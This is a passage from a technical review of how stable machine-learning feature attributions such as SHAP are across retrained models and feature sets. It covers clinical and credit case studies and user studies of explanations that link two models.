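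Over all 47 features, logistic regression had the most stable ranking, with an average correlation of 0.917, while the two tree ensembles averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. For the top five features, the tree ensembles were more stable than logistic regression. Balfaqih and Arief measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists that share four of five features score 0.67. The average overlap was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, but only 0.38 for one of the neural networks. The tree ensembles give many features tiny scores, so the order of features at the bottom of their rankings changes easily.

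They then averaged each model's scores over the 20 runs and compared different models. The top-five overlap averaged 0.44 and fell as low as 0.11 (one shared feature), although the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. Averaging removes most of the retraining noise, so these differences mainly reflect the type of model. The full rankings of different models had correlations between 0.83 and 0.98, higher than the 0.76 to 0.79 for two runs of the same tree ensemble. This does not show that changing the model matters less than retraining it, because Balfaqih and Arief averaged the scores before comparing different models but not before comparing runs of the same ensemble.

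The measured noise can depend considerably on whether the retrained models use the same patients. Caraker and colleagues, in their paper on the attribution impossibility, trained XGBoost 50 times on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. They called a pair of features unstable if more than 10 per cent of the models ranked the two in the less common order. Of the 435 pairs, 162 were unstable when each run had its own training and test patients, compared with 102 when all runs used the same patients.

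Varying only the seed can also make a ranking look more stable than it is. XGBoost's training involves no randomness when every tree uses all rows and columns, so all 50 seeds produced the same ranking with those settings. But when the researchers fixed the seed and trained on different 80 per cent samples of the patients, 45 pairs were unstable.

### Why one ranking cannot suit every model

Two features in the breast cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places in 48 per cent of comparisons between retrained models. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking that places one such feature above the other can be both the same for every model and faithful to each. The theorem applies whenever two models disagree about the order of two features, regardless of the type of model, whether SHAP is used or whether the features are correlated.

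Correlation matters because it makes such disagreement likely. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats all columns alike, each order is equally likely. Real features are rarely interchangeable, so the probability of the less common order depends on the average gap Δ between their scores and on the standard deviation σ of that gap across retrained models. Caraker and colleagues approximate it as

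flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives a flip rate of 16 per cent, and a gap of two gives 2 per cent. The formula worked well on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, except that it predicted too many flips when the gap was less than half a standard deviation.

High correlation alone therefore does not make a pair of features unstable. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2 per cent, because one clearly outweighs the other. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. It is less clear how different two features must be for the pair to be stable. For a correlation of 0.9 and true coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9, one of the paper's tables gives a flip rate of 48 per cent and another gives zero.

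The results for particular types of model rest on further assumptions. The ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) for gradient boosting assumes that importance is proportional to the number of splits and that the first split on a feature captures all of its signal. But one split of a normally distributed feature captures only 2/π of its variance, about 64 per cent. Replacing ρ² with 0.64ρ² lowers the predicted ratio at a correlation of 0.95 from 10.26 to about 2.4, close to the 2.16 that the researchers measured in single-split trees. The corrected formula still fails for deep trees. At a depth of ten, the measured ratio was already 2.23 at a correlation of 0.3.

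The researchers did not test their results for the lasso and random forests, and their argument for random forests is informal. Even if the ratio is close to 1 in large forests, as they predict, the ranking would not be stable, because two interchangeable features can have bars of almost the same length and still swap places in half of the retrained forests. This would mislead someone who reads only the ranks, but hardly anyone who looks at the bars.

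Caraker and colleagues also argue that switching to conditional Shapley values does not solve the problem when two features have equal effects and the same causal position. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because it used the "interventional" setting of the SHAP software, which computes marginal rather than conditional values.

### How common unstable rankings are

To find out how often the problem arises, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, most of them from a machine-learning benchmark collection. They trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each dataset and examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about the order of at least one pair.

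By this definition, 52 of the 77 datasets, or 68 per cent, were unstable. The share was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest. The paper's introduction presents the 68 per cent as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, but the survey did not measure that. A dataset counted as unstable if it had a single pair of correlated features, even if both were near the bottom of the chart.

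The researchers regard 68 per cent as a conservative figure because 20 models would detect a pair with a true flip rate of 10 per cent only about a third of the time. However, the figure could also be too high, because a pair with a true rate of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. If 30 such pairs were independent, the chance that at least one would cross it would be 90 per cent. Datasets with many features have many pairs, so this may partly explain their high share.

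In a simulated loan business, applicants had five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and looked up the top reason for each of 6,602 rejections. For 43 per cent of the rejected applicants, the top reason varied between models.

### Averaging over retrained models

One proposed remedy is to train many models independently and average each feature's mean absolute SHAP value. Averaging tends to cancel out arbitrary differences in which correlated feature each model relies on. If two features are interchangeable, their averages approach the same value, so they should be reported as tied. But because the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, it does not explain the single model a bank or hospital has deployed, which may depend heavily on one of the tied features.

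Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging at least 25 models, but the results with 25 vary. The flip rate within correlated groups fell below 1 per cent in one synthetic test and from 19 to 4 per cent in another, but for worst perimeter and worst area it was still 30 per cent. The paper reports a rate of zero for 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so they had no second average to compare with the first.

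Their own formula explains the slow progress. To bring the flip rate of two averaged scores down to 5 per cent, the number of models M must be at least

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ².

Twenty-five models are enough if the gap is at least a third of its standard deviation. For worst perimeter and worst area, the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives about 120 models.

Averages over finitely many models are almost never exactly equal, so a tie needs a threshold. The paper's rule divides the average gap by its standard error, σ/√M, and declares a tie if the result is below 1.96. That threshold is too low for the researchers' first check, which uses only five models. The usual 5 per cent level then requires 2.78, and a threshold of 1.96 would wrongly rank about 12 per cent of truly tied pairs.

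Averaging over retrained models gave more stable attributions than training one larger model. Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, so the first feature chosen from a correlated group keeps a small advantage that can grow over later trees. In the first-mover study, with features correlated at 0.9, the average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.938 for a single model with about 15,000 trees, 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model and 0.977 for an average over 30 retrained models. A more elaborate method, which deliberately selects models that rely on different features, also reached 0.977. On the breast cancer data, that method reached 0.925, compared with 0.862 for plain averaging and 0.376 for single tuned models.

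Averaging over seeds reduces noise from the data much less than noise from the choice of model. Caraker and colleagues crossed seven simulated datasets with seven seeds to separate the variation in importance due to each source. Their elaborate averaging method reduced the variation from the choice of model by 86 per cent, but the variation from the data by only 31 per cent. The data accounted for about three quarters of the remaining variation.

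### Testing a difference between two feature sets

Retraining alone can change a feature's attribution, so one model per feature set is not enough to show the effect of new features. An analyst can train several models on each feature set and compare the average difference in attribution between sets with the variation between runs on the same set.

Suppose a hospital replaces BMI with waist circumference in a model of heart disease. It trains five models on each feature set and explains the same patients against the same background every time. The invented figures below are mean absolute contributions, in percentage points of predicted risk:

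| Feature and feature set | Five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, with BMI | 4.1, 4.6, 3.8, 4.4, 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.31 |
| Age, with waist | 4.3, 4.0, 4.7, 4.2, 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.25 |
| Blood pressure, with BMI | 2.0, 2.3, 1.9, 2.2, 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.16 |
| Blood pressure, with waist | 2.8, 3.1, 2.9, 3.2, 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.16 |

The standard error of the difference between two means is

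√(s₁²/5 + s₂²/5),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. For age it is 0.18, and the difference of 0.1 is only 0.6 times as large. For blood pressure it is 0.10, and the difference of 0.9 is nine times as large. With five runs on each side, a ratio above about 2.3 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The hospital therefore has good evidence that the swap raised the importance of blood pressure and none that it affected age.

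A hospital that trained only one model on each feature set might have got attributions of 3.8 and 4.7 for age, a rise of 0.9, which is as large as the real change for blood pressure. It might instead have got 4.6 and 4.0, a fall of 0.6.

The test accounts only for sources of variation that change between runs. To find out whether the result would hold for other patients, the hospital should also draw a new sample of training patients for each run and use it for both feature sets. If each run repeats the whole explanation, the spread also includes the explainer's sampling noise. For strongly correlated features, the test is more useful on a grouped score, because noise in the individual scores can hide a change in their total.

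With more runs, the test can detect smaller differences, so the size of the difference still matters. With 500 models on each side and the same averages and spreads, even the 0.1 difference for age would be more than five times its standard error, although few doctors would care about it.

The same logic applies to whole rankings of the features both models share. The analyst calculates the average rank correlation between runs with the same feature set, then between those with different feature sets. If retrained models with BMI have an average correlation of 0.78 with each other and 0.77 with the waist models, the swap has had little detectable effect on the ranking. Both figures must come from single runs because, as the freight study illustrates, averaging the scores on only one side of the comparison can make a change of model look smaller than a change of seed.

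## Results on real data when features are added, removed or unused

On real data, where the true formula is unknown, researchers can still add or remove features and see how the attributions change.

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* uses a Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) credit dataset of 10,459 people, where the task is to predict whether each person will repay a line of credit within two years. It measures the importance of two features as others are added to the analysis. One is the share of a person's credit accounts that carry a balance. The other is the external risk estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies.

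The researchers measure permutation importance and report an interval that covers its range over the Rashomon set, here all the near-best decision trees, with a margin for sampling error. When the share of accounts with a balance is the only feature, its interval lies above zero, but the interval includes zero once other features are added. The external risk estimate is added third, and its interval stays above zero after all the other recorded features have been added.

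An interval that includes zero suggests that some near-best tree does not need the feature. A tree with only one feature has to use it, but a tree with several can often reach almost the same accuracy without one of them. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* distinguishes what a feature predicts by itself from what it adds to all the others. The share of accounts with a balance predicts repayment by itself but seems to add little to the other features. Some good trees may still rely on it heavily, and it is important for a bank that uses one of those trees.

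### Allowing for features that nobody recorded

The FICO data do not include income, which probably helps to predict repayment. The omitted-variable formula gives the effect of leaving out a feature, but only if the analyst has data on it. UNIVERSE, the method in the paper, instead puts bounds on a feature's importance in an ideal model that also knows the unrecorded features. It has four steps:

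1. **Fix the unrecorded features.** If everyone had the same income, the ideal prediction would depend only on the recorded features. Each level of income therefore defines a sub-model that needs no income data.
2. **Limit the sub-models' error.** The analyst chooses the highest error that any sub-model could have when applied to everyone, including people with other incomes.
3. **Collect the candidates.** The analyst finds every model in a chosen class, such as small decision trees, whose error is within this limit plus an allowance for sampling. If the limit is right, the collection very probably contains all the sub-models.
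4. **Report the range.** The analyst computes the feature's importance in every collected model and takes the lowest and highest values.

The final interval is

[lowest importance − τ − α, highest importance + τ + α],

where α allows for error in estimating importance from a sample. The other margin, τ, allows for drift, which is the difference between a feature's importance to a sub-model among the people it describes and its importance to the same sub-model among everyone else.

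An example from the paper's appendix shows why the drift margin is necessary. Two recorded features, x₁ and x₂, are independent coin flips, and an unrecorded feature divides people into two equal groups, A and B. In group A, the outcome equals x₁. In group B, the outcome is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise. The sub-model for group A predicts x₁. It is always right in group A and right half the time in group B, so its overall error is 25 per cent, the lowest any model can achieve without knowing the group.

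Replacing x₁ with random values raises this sub-model's error from 0 to 50 per cent in group A and leaves it at 50 per cent in group B. The importance of x₁ is therefore 25 points on average, as it is in every other model with an error of 25 per cent. But the error of a model that also had the group as an input would rise from 0 to 50 per cent, so the true importance is 50 points and the collected models all give the same wrong value. The drift is 50 points, which widens the interval to between −25 and 75.

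This interval is wider than necessary. The proof multiplies the drift by the share of people outside the group, then drops that factor to get a simpler bound. An analyst who knew that each group contained half of the people could use a margin of 25 points, for an interval from 0 to 50.

A missing feature can also completely hide the importance of other features. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome depends on whether x₁ and x₂ differ in one group, and on whether x₁ and x₃ differ in the other. If the group is not recorded, the best accuracy is 75 per cent, which a model can reach using x₁ with either x₂ or x₃. Dropping just one of these two and refitting therefore does not reduce accuracy. With the group recorded, dropping either one would reduce accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent.

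### What the analyst must assume, and how wide the intervals are

The guarantee depends on the error limit, the drift, and the assumption that the chosen class contains all the sub-models. None of these can be confirmed from the recorded data. The data do give a minimum for the error limit, because a sub-model uses only recorded features and cannot have a lower error than the best possible model using those features. Deciding how far above this minimum to set the limit requires a judgement about what is missing from the data.

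The researchers tested the method on data with a known answer. They split four real datasets, on criminal reoffending, college dropout, FICO credit and wine quality, in half. They fitted a small decision tree to each half, preventing the second tree from using the first tree's features. Then they replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions and hid which half each case belonged to. The outcomes therefore followed a known formula based on the real features and one unrecorded feature, the half each case came from.

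The researchers aimed for intervals that contained the true importance at least 80 per cent of the time. The full method achieved this on all four datasets, with samples of 100 to 500,000 cases. Without the drift margin, it missed this target on the reoffending data, where even a more cautious version reached only 76 per cent with 500,000 cases. These tests support the theorem, but they used the true error limit and drift, which a bank would have to guess.

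The intervals narrow considerably as the sample grows, partly because the sampling allowance in step 3 shrinks. For errors measured between 0 and 1, the allowance is

√( ln(C/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of cases, C is an upper bound on the number of models within the error limit, and δ is the accepted chance of missing one. With C = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it is 21 percentage points for 100 cases, 2.4 points for 8,000 and 0.3 points for 500,000. The choice of model class matters too. Random forests can represent many more functions than small trees, so their intervals were wider.

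In small samples, the range of a feature's importance across near-best models can be unstable. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 resamples from a simulated dataset of 124 cases. The number of near-best trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that a model could perform well without using it. In another, the same feature's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model depends on it. To address this instability, they average the distribution of importance over many resamples.

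### Could another feature replace the external risk estimate?

The researchers also used UNIVERSE to find how strong an unrecorded feature would have to be to make the external risk estimate unnecessary. The best tree had an error of 29 per cent. With no drift, the interval for the estimate's importance reached zero once they allowed sub-models an error of 32 per cent, and with more drift it reached zero at a lower limit. They conclude that more interpretable features could easily replace the estimate, which would let the bank give applicants more useful feedback.

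This goes further than the result. An interval that includes zero means that the data cannot rule out a replacement, but nobody has identified one. In practice, a tree of recorded features that does not depend on the external risk estimate is apparently only about three points less accurate than the best tree. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the bank's costs, and a more complex model might lose more or less accuracy.

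### Clinical models with and without a strong predictor

Clinical researchers often retrain a model without its strongest feature as a check. Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten (2026), in *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease*, predicted deaths among Alzheimer's patients in US hospitals. Their full model knew whether a patient had received palliative care or had a do-not-resuscitate order. A second model did not, because this information is often unavailable at admission. These are the top features by SHAP value, in the order in which the paper lists them:

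| Full model | Model without the two end-of-life features |
|---|---|
| Palliative care | Acute respiratory failure |
| Acute respiratory failure | Sepsis |
| Do-not-resuscitate order | Age |
| Sepsis | Acute kidney injury |
| Acute kidney injury | Urinary tract infection |
| Age | Transfer from another facility |

Among the four features that appear in both columns, only age and kidney injury changed places. One retrained model is not enough to tell whether this swap is more than retraining noise. The predictions changed far more than the order did, with the AUC falling from 0.887 to 0.811, so a stable ranking does not mean that the removed features were dispensable. The abstract says that swallowing difficulties and malnutrition were important in the second model, but neither is among the nine leading features named in the results section.

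The kidney study at the beginning of this report used the same kind of check. When creatinine replaced eGFR as the top feature, Qian and colleagues took this to confirm that the models had learned the underlying disease process rather than artefacts of the data. But the two features had almost equally strong correlations with the outcome (0.46 and −0.48), and a model would make the same substitution if both correlations were artefacts. Their naive Bayes model, whose top feature was the number of red blood cells in urine, is even weaker evidence, because naive Bayes fits each feature separately, so removing one cannot change the others' contributions to the log odds.

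Other studies mainly measure accuracy. *Predicting treatment-related cardiovascular risks in breast cancer patients* reports that removing prior cardiac disease lowered the AUC only from 0.790 to 0.777, and concludes that the model did not rely excessively on it. That conclusion does not follow, because a retrained model can use other features instead, so the loss can be small even if the original model relied heavily on the removed feature. In *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025), removing a diabetes model's top SHAP feature, a rating of general health, changed its accuracy of 0.73 by less than 0.01.

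A change of patients can alter a feature attribution chart as much as a change of features. *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* describes a model whose AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.765 without one potentially circular feature. When the researchers separately repeated the analysis using only the 8,638 cases with a known outcome, only four of the top ten features stayed in the top ten. Two hospitals that use different features and have different charts should therefore first score both models on the same patients.

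Some clinical researchers now avoid ranking closely related features individually. *Development of an interpretable machine-learning model to predict insufficient functional improvement*, a study of stroke patients, interprets SHAP values by group because correlated features can swap ranks or split credit. *Predicting overall survival in synchronous metastatic nasopharyngeal carcinoma* groups the number of organs to which a cancer has spread with the number of tumours in those organs. The two features had a correlation of 0.879.

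### Credit models and protected features

In credit scoring, the feature added or removed is often a protected one, such as sex or race. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained models on data from 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, with and without demographic features. In the models with demographic features, marital status, age and education each had a higher normalized SHAP value than any financial feature. Without them, the most recent repayment status had the highest value.

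Normalized values are hard to compare across feature sets. If they are shares of a total, removing some features raises the shares of the rest, even if their contributions stay the same. For example, if demographic features have 40 per cent of the total and a financial feature has 12 per cent, removing the demographic features raises the financial feature's share to 20 per cent. The share of the most recent repayment status also varied from 0.13 to 0.29 among models that used only financial features, because the models differed in type and in how the researchers balanced the data.

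Navya and colleagues also predicted gender from the other features, with an AUC of up to 0.65. The features therefore carry some information about gender, but the credit models may not use it. Rerunning the models with that information removed from the inputs, as in the audits of indirect influence described earlier, would test this more directly.

*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) compares SHAP with a causal analysis of US mortgage applications. It estimates that race raises the probability of denial by 1.9 percentage points directly and by 6.1 points through other features, such as the ratio of debt to income. SHAP attributed only 0.8 points to race in a model that also received those features. According to the paper, the other features absorb the indirect effect. This would explain why SHAP does not attribute the 6.1 points to race, but not why it attributes less than 1.9.

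The difference in scale may explain the rest. If a yes-or-no feature adds d to the output for a share p of applicants and doesn't interact with other features, its mean absolute contribution is 2p(1 − p)d, at most half of d. If the 0.8 points are a mean absolute contribution, as is usual for a global SHAP score, they are consistent with a direct effect of 1.9 points and p = 0.3. An auditor would therefore need to convert both results to the same quantity before concluding that SHAP understates discrimination.

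### Credit for features that a model does not use

A feature removed from a model can still appear in the attribution chart. In the diabetes model mentioned earlier, conditional values gave credit to seven features that the model did not use. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted this model, a lasso, to data on 442 patients with ten features, using the software's default settings. It explained 35 per cent of the variance in disease progression, with coefficients of 399 for BMI, 291 for one of the blood measurements and 4.9 for blood pressure.

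The other seven features may still carry information about diabetes, and a lasso with a weaker penalty would probably use some of them. When the researchers computed the conditional values by matching patients exactly, adding a tiny amount of noise produced the flat chart described earlier, with identical attributions for all ten features. Averaging over patients with similar values prevented this, but the attributions then depended on how similar the patients had to be.

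The loan and gene experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* favoured different kinds of value. The loan experiment, in which Chen and colleagues used data from the lending site LendingClub, favoured marginal values. Its test suits an applicant who wants a different decision from this model. However, it assumes the applicant could change every feature, and lowering the predicted risk may not lower the real risk.

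In the gene experiment, on data from patients with a blood cancer, conditional values did better than marginal values when the model was a lasso. Keeping marginal values but switching to an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, worked about as well. Estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds.

### Real correlations with a known outcome

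The gene study combined real features with a simulated outcome, so the correlations were realistic and researchers could check attributions against a known answer. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach with sea-surface temperature. They simulated maps of 460 ocean cells with the correlations found in real measurements, then strengthened these correlations in steps. The outcome was a sum of separate functions, one for each cell, so they knew each cell's true contribution. They trained 360 networks, ten for each combination of nine correlation levels and four sample sizes.

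With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation made the agreement between SHAP values and the true contributions much more variable, so some explanations were far worse than others. It did not lower the average agreement, and at first raised it. With a million maps, agreement was consistently high. Each correlation level had its own randomly generated outcome formula, so small differences between levels may come from the formulas.

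Krell and colleagues attribute the variability mainly to the networks learning different functions, rather than to errors in SHAP. In their tests, how well SHAP values matched a network's behaviour changed little as correlation increased. Agreement rose considerably when they grouped cells into two-by-two blocks and scored each block, because networks that relied on different neighbouring cells still relied on the same block.

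Adding up the SHAP values of a block's cells gave almost the same result as scoring the block as a unit. This is expected because the outcome is additive, and sums of Shapley values are reliable when features do not interact. Krell and colleagues note that how features were grouped made a large difference in an earlier study of FogNet, a network that predicts coastal fog, where explanations at different scales could give opposite descriptions of the model's behaviour.

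The networks that agreed most with each other also tended to agree most with the true contributions. Krell and colleagues suggest using agreement between retrained networks as a check on real data, where the true contributions are unknown. The check can detect that networks have learned different functions, but not an error that they all share. In the earlier example of smoking and chewing gum, every accurate linear model of cancer risk that uses gum and earache gives earache a negative coefficient, so retraining would give the same result each time. One would need data on smoking to find that earache has nothing to do with cancer.

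## How people relate explanations from models with different features

A conversion rule is useful only if people reading the charts can apply it. Many of them will already have studied one model's explanation before they see a second model, and what they learned from the first can influence how they judge new cases.

### Carrying an explanation into a new setting

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, asked 153 German property experts to estimate the price per square metre of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. One group had no help, another saw a model's predictions, and a third group also saw the SHAP value of each feature as a number in euros. In these values, a high share of Green voters added about €652 to the predicted price, and a low share subtracted about €613.

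All the experts then priced one flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern city with a very different housing market, without any help. These are their average estimates:

| Help with the earlier flats | Few Green voters | Many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 | €479 |
| Predictions | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
| Predictions and SHAP values | €3,140 | €6,092 | €2,952 |

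The experts who had seen SHAP values apparently applied the western pattern to Chemnitz. The difference in their estimates was more than twice the €1,265 implied by those values. The evidence is stronger for districts with few Green voters (p < 0.05) than for those with many (p < 0.1), and each average comes from a small group because every expert priced only one Chemnitz flat. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the experiment shows that the explanations changed estimates in another market, but not that they made them less accurate.

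The experts also learned more from explanations that matched their beliefs. When they were confident about a feature's effect, a SHAP value with the same sign as their belief influenced their later estimate about three times as strongly as one with the opposite sign. In a second experiment, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest with borrowers. Explanations that confirmed their beliefs had a lasting effect on their decisions, but the one that contradicted their strongest belief had an effect only while they could see it.

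Bauer and colleagues changed the market but kept the same features. When the features change, applying what people learned from one model to another is risky even within one market. In the earlier credit example, a long delay adds two points if the other column counts short delays, but only one point if it counts all late payments. Someone who had learned the first coefficient could apply it to the second model by mistake, because the long-delay column has the same name and contents in both.

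### Explaining only what changes

One remedy is to present the second explanation as a set of changes to the first. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, tried this with a random forest that predicts house prices. They approximated the forest with two linear models that used the same four features, one for houses under 2,500 square feet and one for larger houses. Their explanation lists the coefficients for the smaller houses, then the amounts to add for the larger ones, instead of giving each group a separate list of coefficients. For example, another 1,000 square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house and $120,000 more than that, or $215,000, to the price of a larger one.

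The explanation was fitted with a penalty on the absolute size of these changes. The penalty sets some of them to zero, which leaves fewer numbers to remember but makes the explanation slightly less faithful. It differed from the forest's predictions by about $54,000 on average, compared with $49,000 for separate explanations and $68,000 for a single linear model of all houses.

In an online study, 160 people each learned from one type of explanation and then estimated the forest's predictions with the explanation hidden. People who learned from the incremental explanation or the single linear model took 47 seconds on average, compared with 56 seconds for those who learned from separate explanations or from LIME, which gave a new set of coefficients for each house. The incremental and separate explanations led to about equally accurate estimates, and both led to more accurate estimates than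 the single model. People who learned from these two types did not differ significantly in how well they recalled the coefficients or how helpful they found the explanation.

The method works because every coefficient in the second list has a counterpart in the first. If one model uses air pressure and the other temperature, the first model has no temperature coefficient to adjust.

### Fitting two explanations and the link between them

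Wang and colleagues fill this gap with the transpose rule, which converts the coefficients of one linear model into those of another. Their method, Transferable XAI, takes two neural networks that predict the same outcome from different features, approximates each with a linear explanation, and fits the two explanations together. The first explanation's coefficients, w_old, are fitted freely, and the second's must equal Mᵀw_old, where M is the matrix that turns the new features into the old ones.

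The fitting procedure chooses w_old and M to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = E_old + E_new + λ × P(M)

E_old and E_new are the mean squared differences between each explanation and its network's predictions. The penalty P(M) keeps the matrix simple. For features that both models use, it adds up each cell's distance from 1 where a feature is paired with itself and from 0 elsewhere. For all other cells, it adds up their absolute values. The penalty is therefore small when the matrix leaves shared features unchanged and contains few other links. A larger λ gives simplicity more weight.

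In one example from the study's tutorial, the first model uses pressure, with a coefficient of −1.8, and the second uses temperature. The cell that links them is −0.7, so each degree above average corresponds to a pressure 0.7 units below average. The temperature coefficient is −1.8 × −0.7, or about 1.3. On a day 10 degrees warmer than average, temperature adds about 13 micrograms per cubic metre to the predicted pollution. Converting the 10 degrees into a pressure 7 units below average and multiplying by −1.8 gives the same result, apart from rounding.

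Linking the explanations barely reduced their accuracy. For air pollution, the explanations accounted for 97 and 99 per cent of the variance in the two networks' predictions, whether linked or separate. For health risk, linking lowered the figures from 70 and 69 per cent to 69 and 68 per cent. Users may not notice such a small loss. In an experiment with 200 people, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found that some differences in the correctness of explanations did not affect how well people understood a simulated AI.

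However, the published loss has no term for whether M converts the feature values correctly. M only has to produce coefficients that reproduce the second network's predictions. Suppose the first explanation has coefficients of 2 for BMI and 8 for high blood pressure, and the second needs a coefficient of 0.8 for weight. Linking weight to BMI would need a cell of 0.4 in M, because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Linking weight to blood pressure would need only 0.1, so it would incur a smaller penalty, even though BMI is calculated from weight.

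The penalty also depends on the features' units unless the features are standardized. Near the baseline person in the earlier BMI example, the link from height to BMI is −28 per metre but −0.28 per centimetre, so recording height in metres makes the penalty for the same link 100 times as large. The matrices in the study were apparently more sensible than these problems might suggest, since one participant described BMI as depending on weight and height but not on the other features. Still, a cell in M is evidence of how two features are related only after someone checks it against the data.

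### What the participants saw and did

For each case, the interface shows a table with each feature's difference from the average, coefficient and contribution, and puts the sum next to the network's own prediction. Users of the linked explanation also see the matrix, which Wang and colleagues rotated 45 degrees so that people could read it from either side. A button switches between converting feature values and converting coefficients, and hovering over a cell shows the calculation. The researchers had abandoned two earlier designs. Pilot users found a matrix inside the table overwhelming, and the lines between features in a diagram became tangled.

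The study had two applications, one based on a US health survey and the other on hourly measurements in Beijing:

| Application | Features in both models | Only in one model | Only in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health risk | Age, average blood sugar, relative with diabetes | BMI, high blood pressure | Weight, height |
| Air pollution | Sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide, carbon monoxide, wind speed | Pressure | Temperature |

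The researchers interviewed 14 students as they used the system, then ran an online experiment with 222 people. Each online participant worked on one application and saw its two models in random order. Everyone received an explanation of the first model. For the second, they received no explanation, a separate one or a linked one. If the groups were equal, each combination of explanation type and application had about 37 people.

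The order of the models matters for the linked explanation because M must express the first model's features in terms of the second's. Weight and height approximate BMI well, but BMI and blood pressure provide little information about height. People who started with the weight and height model therefore had a link with less factual basis. The reported tests do not analyze the two orders separately.

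Each participant worked through 20 cases. They first estimated the output from the feature values alone, then saw whatever explanation their group received, estimated again, and checked their answers. Afterwards they rated how strongly each feature in one model was related to each feature in the other, typed the coefficients from memory, and rated the system.

### Accuracy, recall and understanding

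Wang and colleagues made 70 statistical comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent level, three or four of these would appear significant by chance even if the explanations made no difference. They therefore applied a correction that lowered the threshold to p = 0.0114. The table shows whether the three types of explanation differed on each measure:

| Measure | Air pollution | Health risk |
|---|---|---|
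| Prediction accuracy over both models | 0.0193, not significant | 0.0379, not significant |
| Different effects on accuracy for the first and second model | < 0.0001, significant | 0.0003, significant |
| Recall of the first model's coefficients | Not significant | Not significant |
| Recall of the second model's coefficients | 0.0105, significant | < 0.0001, significant |
| Understanding of how features relate | 0.0106, significant | 0.0148, not significant |
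| Following the right model's explanation | Not significant | Not significant |
| Perceived helpfulness, ease of use and clarity | Not significant | Not significant |

"Prediction accuracy" here means how closely people estimated the output of the linear explanation, not the output of the network. The type of explanation had no significant overall effect on this accuracy, but its effect differed between the two models. Some difference is expected because only the second model's explanation varied between groups.

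For health risk, linked and separate explanations helped people predict the second model about equally well, and both helped more than no explanation. The linked group did better than the others on the first model, although everyone had the same explanation of it. The linked group may have benefited from extra practice, because their interface shows the first model's coefficients again while people work on the second.

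Recall of the second model's coefficients is a weak test of linked explanations, because the group without an explanation never saw those coefficients and had to guess them. For health risk, the group given linked explanations recalled the coefficients about as well as the group given separate ones. For air pollution, the paper reports better recall with linked explanations, but the overall test only narrowly passes the corrected significance threshold.

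The clearest benefit was in understanding how the features relate, though this was also limited. In air pollution, the linked group outperformed both of the others. The paper reports the same advantage for health risk, but the overall test there did not reach the significance threshold. The comparison also favours the linked group, because participants were asked about relations that this group had seen in the matrix and the others had to work out. The results may differ between the applications because the amount to learn differed. The air pollution models need only one link, between pressure and temperature, while the health models have two features on each side and so allow four.

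Wang and colleagues also measured whether people's estimates were closer to the explanation of the model in question than to the other model's, which directly tests whether people mixed up the two. The paper reports an improvement for air pollution, but the type of explanation had no significant effect in either application.

The study therefore gives some evidence that a matrix can teach people one unfamiliar relation between features, but little evidence that it helps them predict or remember the second model better than an ordinary list of coefficients does.

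The researchers had more success when the features stayed the same and the outcome changed, for example from diabetes to heart disease. In this experiment, with 400 people, the tests of whether people understood the relations passed the corrected significance threshold in both applications. A linked explanation of this kind needs only one multiplier per feature. Age, for example, counted 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes. Five features require five multipliers, while a matrix relating two sets of five features has 25 cells, even if most are 0 or 1.

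### Copied coefficients and false matches

In the interviews, students who had no explanation of the second model tended to reuse the first model's coefficients. One copied them by their position in the table, including those of features that the second model did not have. Another changed them by only about 10 per cent.

Copying one feature's coefficient to another can reverse the sign of an effect. In the air pollution example, someone who copies pressure's coefficient of −1.8 to temperature would calculate a contribution of −18 on a day 10 degrees warmer than average, when the correct contribution is about +13.

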